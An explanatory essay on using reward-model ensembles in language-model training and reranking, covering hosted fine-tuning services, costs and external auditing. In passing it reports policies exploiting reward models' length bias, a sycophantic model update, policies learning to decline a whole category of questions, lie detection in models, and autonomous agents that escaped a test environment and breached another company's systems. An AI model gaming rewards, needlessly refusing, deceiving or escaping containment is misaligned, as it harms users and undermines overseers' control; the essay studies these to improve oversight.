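Combining unrelated reward models can give worse results than using the best one alone. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B in repeated rounds of sampling, scoring and DPO, picking one reward model for each batch of prompts. Averaged over three reasoning datasets, this method was 2.67 percentage points more accurate than combining all the scores, and training took half as long. It beat the best single reward model by 1.45 points, so combining the scores was about 1.2 points worse than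 using that model alone. However, the method favours reward models whose rankings the policy learns easily, so it offers little protection against an error that is also easy to learn.

### What stored scores miss

As training changes the policy, it starts to generate responses that no ensemble member has scored. In reinforcement learning, the ensemble scores these new responses, and a penalty for disagreement among its members can lower their reward. Training on stored scores lacks this correction because the ensemble never scores the new responses.

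Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much ensemble members disagree on these new responses. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, they sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty and between separately pretrained models. Scores computed before training do not capture this later disagreement.

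Preference training can also move the policy far from the responses it learned from. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the DPO loss can reach its minimum with nearly all the probability on text that appears in no training pair, leaving even the preferred responses very unlikely. Matching finite margins avoids this in the single-pair case they analyse, but their general proof that margin matching gives the same policy as reinforcement learning requires data covering every possible response.

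Fresh responses recover most of the lost performance. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they updated the model that generates the training responses. The reward came from an answer checker for mathematics and from a single 8-billion-parameter reward model for general instructions.

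| Training | Instructions, win rate | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO, responses from the starting policy only | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO, generator updated every step | 75.2% | 58.1% |

On mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, at 58.9%. On general instructions, updating it every 100 steps made training too unstable. Those runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, so updating every ten steps means up to 150 rounds of sampling and scoring. A developer who submits each round as a separate fine-tuning job would probably manage only a few rounds, and the experiments don't show how much of the gap that would close.

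More rounds also give the policy more chances to exploit the reward model. On general instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length, so they chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit the effect. An ensemble whose members all share this bias would need the same correction.

A developer who lacks the compute for repeated rounds can still run the ensemble once on the finished policy. Sampling and scoring one response to each of 1,000 prompts takes 12,000NT with five full-size members, about as much as reranking 63 live queries. If the members disagree much more about these responses than about the stored ones, the policy has probably moved beyond the range where the stored scores were a useful guide.

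One compromise is to train offline first and then switch to reinforcement learning, but Sahoo and colleagues report that cautious offline training makes this riskier. They trained a policy with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β is meant to hold the policy closer to its starting point, and then optimized each resulting policy against an ensemble of three reward models. They compared the ensemble's reward with true accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and added up the gaps wherever the reward was ahead. This total rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146. The finding is too weak to guide the choice of β, because three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the total leaves out negative gaps, which reached −3 million in the run with the lowest β.

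## Hosted training services and how much of the loop a customer controls

Training a policy against an ensemble requires a cluster and training software, but a customer can rent both. Some providers ask the customer only to define the reward, and they handle the sampling, scoring and weight updates. Others run only the GPU work and leave the rest of the training loop to the customer's program. The choice of service largely determines whether customers can use their own reward models or only the judges the provider offers.

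OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning is the clearest example of a service where the customer defines only the reward. OpenAI is closing the service, but Microsoft's service uses almost the same reward definitions, so the formulas below still apply there.

### An ensemble written as a formula

According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer uploads prompts and a grader, which is a rule for scoring responses, and the platform runs the rest of the loop. The service could train only o4-mini, a reasoning model.

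A grader can compare strings, run a Python function, or prompt another OpenAI model to give a score. A multigrader combines several of these through a formula. This one takes the minimum of three model graders (each entry also needs a name, a grading prompt and a score range):

```
{
  "type": "multi",
  "graders": {
    "a": { "type": "score_model", "model": "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", ... },
    "b": { "type": "score_model", "model": "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", ... },
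    "c": { "type": "score_model", "model": "o3-2025-04-16", ... }
  },
  "calculate_output": "min(min(a, b), c)"
}
```

OpenAI's *Graders* lists what the formula may contain: the four arithmetic operations, powers, and the functions min, max, abs, floor, ceil, exp, sqrt and log. That covers all five common aggregation rules. The variance is easiest to write using the differences between pairs of scores:

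variance = [(a − b)² + (a − c)² + (b − c)²] / 9

The table applies each rule to two invented responses. Response A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 from the three graders, and response B scores 0.6 from all three.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | `(a + b + c) / 3` | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Median | `a + b + c - min(min(a, b), c) - max(max(a, b), c)` | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | `min(min(a, b), c)` | 0.30 | 0.60 |
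| Variance penalty, λ = 1.5 | `(a + b + c) / 3 - 1.5 * ((a - b)^2 + (a - c)^2 + (b - c)^2) / 9` | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, κ = 0.5 | `(a + b + c) / 3 - 0.5 * sqrt((a - b)^2 + (a - c)^2 + (b - c)^2) / 3` | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Exact adversarial reward, β = 0.1 | `0.1 * log(3 / (1/exp(10*a) + 1/exp(10*b) + 1/exp(10*c)))` | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The last row is Hahami and colleagues' exact expression.

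Penalty weights from experiments with trained reward models don't carry over to these scores. Three scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 2/9, so the λ of 0.1 in Coste and colleagues' disagreement measurements would lower a reward by at most about 0.02. In the example, B gets a higher reward than A only when λ exceeds 1.25. But when λ exceeds 1.5, a response that one grader scores 1 and the other two score 0 gets a lower reward than a response that all three score 0.

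When a model grader returns something other than a number, the platform records a score of 0. Taking the minimum of the graders' scores then gives the response a 0, and a variance penalty treats the failure as strong disagreement. If each of three graders fails independently on 1% of responses, about 3% of responses get a minimum of 0 because a grader failed.

### Bringing reward models of one's own

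OpenAI's limits almost entirely prevent customers from using their own reward models. Customers must choose model graders from a list of nine OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and some of their smaller versions. Because all the graders in such an ensemble come from one company, they may share more errors than graders from different companies would.

A Python grader can't call a reward model hosted elsewhere because it has no network access. It can't contain one either, because the uploaded code must be smaller than 256 kB. The smallest ensemble members in Coste and colleagues' experiments, with 7 million parameters, would need 14 MB at 16-bit precision. The grader's 2 GB of memory could hold nearly a billion parameters at that precision. The available packages include NumPy and scikit-learn but not PyTorch, and each grading run is limited to two minutes and two processor cores.

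A small Python grader can still help an ensemble by correcting a bias that all the judges share, such as the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. A customer who already knows about the bias can write a grader that detects lists and have the multigrader subtract a fixed amount from the score when it finds one.

Customers can't place one multigrader inside another, but this limits them little. For example, if each judge scores accuracy and clarity separately and the customer wants the lowest of the judges' averages, all the graders can go into one multigrader with a formula such as `min((a1 + a2) / 2, (b1 + b2) / 2)`. Python graders are more restrictive because they receive only the response and its row of training data. They can't process the other graders' scores, so any aggregation rule has to fit into the multigrader's formula.

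Graders also receive one response at a time, so they can't centre scores within a group of rollouts. Centring matters less for judges that use an absolute scale than for reward models trained on pairs, but one judge may still be stricter than another on certain prompts. A customer could measure each judge's average score for each prompt on the starting policy's responses and store these averages in the training data. A Python grader could then return them for the formula to subtract. The averages would become outdated as the policy changed.

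Customers can use their own reward models outside the training loop. These models can choose the best of many sampled answers as the reference answer for graders to compare against, score samples from saved checkpoints to help decide when to stop training, and rerank the finished model's responses. OpenAI's platform also offered preference fine-tuning on pairs of responses, and an outside ensemble could label every pair in advance.

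### What a job cost

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices core training for o4-mini at $100 per hour. The charge covers time spent sampling, grading, updating the weights and running validation, but not time spent waiting in the queue or checking the data. In one of the guide's examples, a six-hour job has four billable hours and costs $400.

Customers also pay normal API rates for the tokens that model graders use. An ensemble can therefore raise the bill through both extra tokens and extra training time. Suppose grading takes 10% of a four-hour job with one grader. If the platform ran three such graders in sequence, the job would take 48 minutes longer and cost another $80, plus the extra tokens. If it ran them in parallel, the only added cost would be the extra tokens.

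The choice of grader can affect training time and cost more than the number of graders. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model may take ten times as long to grade as a non-reasoning one. In the same job, switching the single grader to a reasoning model would add 3.6 hours, or $360. One slow grader would cause this delay even in an ensemble that runs in parallel.

### The closure of OpenAI's service

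On May 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that organizations that had never used its fine-tuning platform could no longer create training jobs. On July 2, it also excluded organizations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

Reinforcement fine-tuning had an earlier end date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini, the only model the service could train, and customers' fine-tuned versions of it to shut down on October 23, 2026. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among upcoming shutdowns. The January deadline therefore matters mainly for supervised and preference fine-tuning, which use other models.

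Of the nine models permitted as graders, four were due to be withdrawn on October 23, o3 on December 11, and the other four on January 14, 2027.

OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models available until it shuts down the models they are based on. GPT-4.1 shuts down on January 14, so a version of it fine-tuned on the last permitted day would work for only eight days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

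### What remains in late 2026

Microsoft still offers reinforcement fine-tuning through Foundry, its platform for building with AI models, though mostly to existing customers. Other services let the customer's program direct training one step at a time. Thinking Machines, an AI company, sells one called Tinker, and the infrastructure companies Fireworks AI and Baseten offer similar services.

| Service | Who computes the reward | Models it can train | Outside reward models | Who pays for scoring |
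|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the closure | OpenAI, using the customer's graders | o4-mini | No | Customer, by token and training time |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft, using the customer's graders | o4-mini for existing customers, GPT-5 by invitation | Only through a private preview | Customer |
| Tinker | Customer's program | Open-weight models, with LoRA adapters | Any | Customer, wherever the members run |
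| Fireworks AI and Baseten | Customer's program | Open-weight models | Any | Customer, wherever the members run |

#### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a multigrader with the same operators and functions as OpenAI's, so a customer can copy the formulas above. The Python grader has nearly the same limits, with one processor core instead of two. The service pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000 in total, and sets no further automatic limit if the customer resumes it.

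Foundry also has an endpoint grader, which sends each response to an outside server for scoring. A customer could run five of their own reward models behind one web address, combine the scores there in any way, and return a single number. This would remove the restrictions on models, code size and formulas, but the customer would have to host the reward models and keep them fast enough not to delay training. Microsoft offers the endpoint grader only in private preview and hasn't published its interface.

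The settings Microsoft lists for reinforcement fine-tuning include the amount of exploration and the reasoning effort, but no KL coefficient. Customers can't add a KL term through a grader either, since graders don't receive the response's probabilities. So customers can write the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested, but they can't set the small KL penalty it needed to prevent overoptimization.

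Microsoft suggests detecting reward hacking by watching whether the average reward on training prompts diverges from the average on validation prompts. This check can miss reward hacking because the same grader scores both sets, and an overoptimized policy usually earns more on new prompts too. Microsoft's April update (Microsoft, 2026) offers a better method, inspecting outputs during training and looking for rewards that improve while visible quality falls.

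The range of models is also shrinking. Microsoft scheduled o4-mini to retire on October 16, 2026, which ended training for new customers. Existing customers can keep training it until at least April 16, 2027, and can use the models they train until October 16, 2027. GPT-5's retirement date is February 6, 2027.

All five models Microsoft had named as graders were due to retire from Foundry by mid-October 2026. Microsoft may keep them running for training jobs, since graders don't need their own deployment, but a customer should confirm this before designing an ensemble around them.

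#### Running the loop through Tinker

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* divides the work differently. The customer writes the training loop as a program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU, and the program calls Tinker whenever it needs the policy. With an ensemble, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The program asks Tinker to sample a group of responses to each prompt and receives the text and token probabilities.
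2. It sends the responses to the ensemble members, wherever they run.
3. It centres the scores, applies the aggregation rule and computes the advantages.
4. It returns the tokens, their probabilities and the advantages to Tinker, which computes the gradients.
5. It asks Tinker to update the weights, then samples the next group from the updated policy.

Tinker works the same way however the program computes the advantages, so the customer can use reward models from several companies, retrain them partway through training, or log each ensemble member's scores to watch for disagreement.

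The customer also controls the KL term. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains that Tinker's built-in versions of REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient algorithm) and PPO leave it out, and that customers can subtract it from the reward instead. They could multiply the term by the variance across ensemble members, as Banerjee and colleagues did.

Customers can write their own loss function when the built-in ones don't fit their objective. According to Fireworks AI, whose service uses Tinker's software, the provider's GPUs compute the log probability of each token and send them to the customer's machine. The customer's code computes the loss and how it changes with each log probability, then sends those gradients back so the GPUs can finish the calculation. The weights and internal states stay with the provider.

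A customer can also train the ensemble members on Tinker. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook*, a collection of example programs, includes a pipeline that trains a reward model and then a policy. Tinker's losses act on token probabilities, so a member's score would come from those probabilities, for example the log probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. A customer who wants a conventional reward model with a linear head would have to train and run it elsewhere.

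#### The cost of an ensemble on Tinker

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate prices for reading, writing and training on tokens. For Qwen3-8B, a million tokens cost $0.195 to read, $0.60 to write and $0.44 to train on. One million rollouts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $600 to generate and $440 to train on, excluding the prompts and the KL term.

If the ensemble members are also based on Qwen3-8B and run on Tinker, it costs $195 per member to read all the rollouts. Going from one member to five raises the total cost by 63%, from $1,235 to $2,015. This is close to the 67% increase in operations for a run with no critic and one update.

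Smaller ensemble members don't necessarily save money at these prices. Qwen3.5-4B has half as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but costs 33 cents per million tokens read. Using a larger policy changes the ensemble's share of the cost much more. Generating and training on the same number of tokens with Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would cost $57,000, and five Qwen3-8B members would add less than 2% to that.

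Token prices also make slow scoring less expensive than it was under OpenAI's hourly rate. If the ensemble takes an extra minute to score a batch, the run finishes later but Tinker's bill stays the same. Baseten offers both kinds of billing. It charges for a dedicated run for as long as the run holds its GPUs, including while they wait for scores, whereas an idle serverless run uses no billable tokens. Fireworks AI bills separately for the trainer and the deployment that generates rollouts, and advises customers to delete or scale down both when they finish.

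#### Limits of the step-by-step services

Tinker trains LoRA adapters and can't update all of a model's weights. Thinking Machines believes adapters perform as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes, especially reinforcement learning. The services also can't train closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so controlling the loop doesn't help a customer who wants to change one of those models.

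Thinking Machines also retired 19 models from Tinker on June 12, 2026, including every Llama model it then offered. But customers can download their trained weights and run them elsewhere, so they can keep using a policy or an ensemble member after Tinker retires its base model, whereas a fine-tuned OpenAI model becomes unusable when its base shuts down.

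## Who can apply each mode inside and outside a lab

Almost anyone who can sample a model can use an ensemble to rerank its outputs, but only the people who set the reward in a training run can use one during training. Even inside an AI lab, those people may not be on the team that studies reward hacking or the team that serves the finished model.

| Actor | Reranking | Ensemble reward in training | Main obstacle |
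|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs reinforcement learning | Yes, on any checkpoint | Yes | GPU capacity and tuning runs |
| Safety team that doesn't own the run | Yes, as a test on checkpoints it can sample | Only if the run's owner agrees | Permission |
| Team that serves the model | Yes, for all its users | No, but it can pass on selected responses for fine-tuning | Compute and delay on every query |
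| Business using an API | Yes, for its own users | Rarely on closed models, though it can rent a training loop for open-weight ones | The provider's prices and limits |
| Group with open weights and its own GPUs | Yes | Yes, on its own copy | Suitable reward models and failed runs |
| Outside auditor or regulator | Yes, as a test of the outputs | No | Access to training records |

### Teams inside the lab

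The team that runs reinforcement learning can change the reward function. In a run with no critic, going from one reward model to five adds 8% to 67% to the operations per rollout, depending on the reward models' size. Fitting large reward models onto GPUs that the policy already fills can be harder than providing the extra compute.

*G-Core* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trainer that Tencent has used for models behind WeChat features. The usual approach moves the policy out of GPU memory after generation and loads the judge in its place, which takes 30 to 60 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model. Loading five such judges in turn would take two and a half to five minutes, which is tolerable when generation and training take tens of minutes.

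The delay grows if the trainer discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples replacements, because the judges must score each new round. G-Core therefore gives the policy and the judge separate GPUs during generation and scoring, and moves GPUs from the less busy one to the other. It then uses all the GPUs for the weight update.

A safety team that doesn't own the training run can learn a lot from saved rollouts. Scoring 1% of them with an ensemble of five full-size reward models adds less than 1% to the run's computing operations. The team can report which kinds of response get conflicting scores, or use reranking to show which responses the ensemble scores highest. Neither changes the weights of the model being trained. To train with the ensemble, the run's owner has to accept a penalty that may lower the scores the run is meant to raise, as it did on summaries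 in Ono and colleagues' experiments.

The safety team and the run's owner can share control by having the safety team host the ensemble on its own server. The trainer sends rollouts there and gets back one reward for each. The safety team chooses the members and keeps their individual scores, while the run's owner sets the KL coefficient and chooses the checkpoint. A server failure would stall training, so the teams need to decide beforehand what the trainer does when scores don't arrive. They should also decide how much disagreement among the members would stop the run, since that will be harder to settle once a checkpoint looks good on other measures.

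The serving team has more control over sampling than any customer does. It can set the temperature and process the prompt once for all n samples. Its problem is the compute each query takes. With 16 samples and five full-size ensemble members, a query takes 96 times as much compute as a plain answer, or 24 times as much if the members are a tenth of that size.

Reranking responses to only some queries takes less compute. If the team reranks for 1% of queries, such as those about medicine, the average query takes 1.95 times as many operations as it would without reranking if the ensemble members are full-size, and 1.23 times as many if they are small. The team still needs a way to identify those queries, and responses to any it misses will be sent without reranking.

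A serving team could reuse the ensemble members from training, but they are probably the wrong ones for reranking. During training, the policy learned what those members overrate, so they will tend to give high scores to responses that reranking should reject. A lab that plans to use both modes should keep a few members out of policy training.

### What labs have published

Google DeepMind has used several reward models in training, but merged them first. Its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, along with rewards from running code and from known answers to mathematics problems. The company used improved versions of WARM and BOND. The section on instruction tuning doesn't give the number of reward models averaged or compare the result with using a single one.

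The equivalent section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training as similar to Gemma 3's but names no reward models, so outsiders can't tell whether the averaging continued.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes using an ensemble one stage earlier, to label training data for a single reward model. Several reward models relabelled about 4 million lower-quality samples, and Cohere trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on them. It then trained that model on about 350,000 better samples, some of which also had ensemble labels. If the ensemble's label contradicted the human annotators, Cohere moved the sample to the lower-quality set. The finished reward model supplied scores for online preference learning.

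This approach runs the ensemble once per training sample instead of once per rollout. However, the policy still trains against one network, which can have its own errors, and with only one network there is no disagreement between models to penalize.

Cohere also used best-of-n to make training data for its multilingual work. It collected responses from all its specialized models, scored them with internal reward models and trained on the best. Human evaluators found that such responses could match or beat the human-written references in many multilingual datasets.

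Other developers limit their exposure to a flawed reward model without using an ensemble. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses one downloaded 8-billion-parameter reward model in its last training stage, so the policy has less time to exploit it. That stage leaves out instruction-following and agent prompts because the reward model couldn't reliably judge complex constraints. JetBrains didn't need a reward model for Mellum 2 because, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program can check whether the answer to each prompt in its reinforcement learning data is correct.

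Each preference reward in these reports comes from a single network, but labs may use ensembles that they don't describe. OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, but withheld further details of the training method, citing competition and safety. It described one of the rewards behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update only after the update had gone wrong.

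### Businesses that use an API

A business can rerank a hosted model's responses without asking the provider. At the GPT-6.1 Sol prices and token counts used earlier, generating 16 summaries of each of 1,000 contracts would cost about $1,800, compared with $130 for one summary of each. To score the summaries, the business also has to host the ensemble members or pay for model judges.

An outside user can, however, use knowledge that the provider lacks. For example, a law firm can train ensemble members on its own lawyers' judgements. If the firm finds an error that all the members reward, it can add a rule against that error the same day instead of waiting for a new model.

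### Open weights and one's own GPUs

A group that downloads an open-weight policy can rerank its responses or train it, and free software supports both. In 2024, few training frameworks supported several reward models. *OpenRLHF* (2024) lists this support as a feature of its own framework and as missing from three others, including TRL.

Most frameworks now let the operator supply the reward through custom code:

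- OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* offers a choice of a trained reward model, a remote server or a local Python function. A server or function can run any number of members and return one reward.
- Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes custom reward functions, whose scores TRL logs separately. According to *grpo trainer*, a third-party copy of the reference page, each function can have its own weight, and the weights are equal by default.
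- NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* shows how to use a trained reward model as an environment for GRPO. The example configuration names one model, so an ensemble would need some extra code.

An operator can use TRL's reward weights to average the members' scores, but not to take their minimum or penalize disagreement. For either of those, the operator has to call all the members inside one reward function. TRL then logs only the combined score unless the function also records each member's score.

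#### A real training budget

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the compute a small group used for reinforcement learning. The group trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese, using 4 to 16 H100 GPUs at a time. The successful reinforcement learning runs took 1,697 GPU-hours. Three failed attempts with the larger model brought the total to 2,472, nearly nine times as much as supervised fine-tuning and DPO combined. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning stage would cost about $7,400.

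None of that went to a reward model, because the rewards came from rules and automatic checks, which took 0.003 hours over the 150 steps of the first part of training.

An ensemble might add little compute. In the second part, the larger model generated 57,600 rollouts averaging about 3,700 tokens, or 213 million tokens. Five ensemble members with 8 billion parameters each would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to score them. On an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, that would take 12 GPU-hours, or 1% of the 1,223 GPU-hours that this part used.

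The ensemble members would do more arithmetic than the policy, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. They would still add little time because generation took 87% of each step, and the GPUs spent part of that time waiting for a few very long responses. If the group couldn't fit the members on its existing GPUs and reserved two more for the whole run, the added compute would rise to 153 GPU-hours, about an eighth of the run's original total.

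Failed runs and tuning are likely to use more compute than scoring. Cheng and colleagues' first attempt with the larger model reached a higher validation reward than any later one, but the entropy (randomness) of the policy's outputs had fallen by 82%. The third attempt ran out of memory after two steps, and ensemble members on the same GPUs would have left even less memory. The team had enough compute for only one completed run of each stage at each size. Trying three penalty weights with the larger model instead of one would have taken about 2,450 more GPU-hours, roughly doubling the compute budget.

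Finding suitable ensemble members could be even harder. Cheng and colleagues found no open-weight model that could write colloquial Cantonese, and they lacked the resources to collect human preferences for DPO, so they used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Five reward models that can't judge the language well might all give similar but wrong scores.

### Outside auditors and regulators

Sampling access, which the auditing literature calls black-box access, is usually the least an auditor gets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should also be the minimum requirement, because it provides direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice. Sampling access doesn't show how the system works inside.

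With sampling access, an auditor can collect responses to a fixed set of prompts, score them with an independent ensemble, and ask people to check the responses on which the members disagree. If the policy has learned to exploit a popular open reward model that is in the ensemble, that member should favour the policy's responses over another model's by much more than the other members do.

If an error occurs in 1% of responses, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Generating 300 responses of 1,000 tokens each costs $12 at Claude Fable 5.2's price for output tokens.

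The auditor's ensemble can miss the same errors as the developer's reward model. Rentschler and Roberts found that most of their four judges endorsed the same faulty reasoning. An auditor should therefore also measure simple features, such as length and the share of answers formatted as lists, and compare them across versions of the model.

#### Why outputs don't reveal the reward

Even a perfect record of a policy's behaviour can't show whether its developer used an ensemble. In the ideal case that DPO relies on, the reward equals β log(π/π₀) up to a constant for each prompt, where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the reference policy. If training multiplied the odds of one response against another by e², their rewards differed by 2β, which is 0.02 if β was 0.01 and 0.2 if β was 0.1. To recover the reward, an auditor would need β and the probabilities from both policies, which sampling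 access doesn't provide.

The recovered reward would still be a single number for each response. One reward model could give the same numbers as an ensemble, and if it did so for every response, the two would produce the same policy.

Auditors also can't tell from a reranked service's outputs whether good behaviour comes from the weights or from a filter, because they see only the responses the reranker selected.

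#### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much deeper access helps with three audit tasks. In one, a developer sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. A detector given only the predicted class did no better than chance, however many queries it could make, but it improved with access to the raw score and internal layers. These were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the result is only a loose guide to detecting hidden filters on a language model.

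Another task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. Detectors trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer had an average AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without that access (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With full access and the most data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. Access to internal layers therefore helps, but it can't guarantee that an auditor will recognize an unfamiliar problem.

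An auditor could answer the question about the reward more directly with training records. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. To verify an ensemble, an auditor would want the reward code, the member models and their logged scores.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends sampling access with generous rate limits at a minimum, and suggests that higher assurance will probably require access to weights or internal activations, or permission to fine-tune the model. It also recommends access to internal risk assessments, decision logs and staff. For this purpose, a decision log and an interview with the training team could be more useful than the policy's weights.

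#### What the rules require

Goyal and colleagues say it is still unresolved how much access auditors should get. They describe a move toward mandatory audits and related assessments, citing recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union, and proposed US federal legislation that would require audits of frontier AI companies. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk, so developers would rarely have to report a model that learned to flatter users or pad its answers.

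Even a serious incident may not give outsiders much access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. They also report that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report. The incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. An auditor who wants reward logs will probably have to negotiate for them, and companies have reasons to refuse, including protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

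### Where responsibility should sit

A business that reranks responses with a reward model ensemble doesn't have to wait for the developer to retrain the model, and it can apply its own standards. But this filter protects only that business's users. Every other business has to build its own, and together these filters can soon use more compute than one training run. Many businesses won't build a filter, and people who use the model directly usually can't build one.

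A penalty in training reaches all these users without adding compute per query, but it also passes the ensemble's mistakes on to them. In Yue and Vance's experiments, policies learned to decline a whole category of questions because their judges had wrongly rejected correct answers. A customer can't easily fix that by reranking, since few of the samples will contain an answer. Customers also depend on the developer to use the penalty, and have no reliable way to check whether it did.

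Most of the responsibility should still rest with the developer, because only the developer can inspect rollouts during training, stop a run and release an earlier checkpoint. Developers could make their choices easier to examine by publishing the number of ensemble members, the aggregation rule and the penalty weight, none of which exposes the model's weights. Businesses are better placed to catch errors specific to their work, such as a citation that only a specialist would recognize as false. A developer that releases open weights bears more of the responsibility, because a filter on its own service doesn't protect people who run their own copies.
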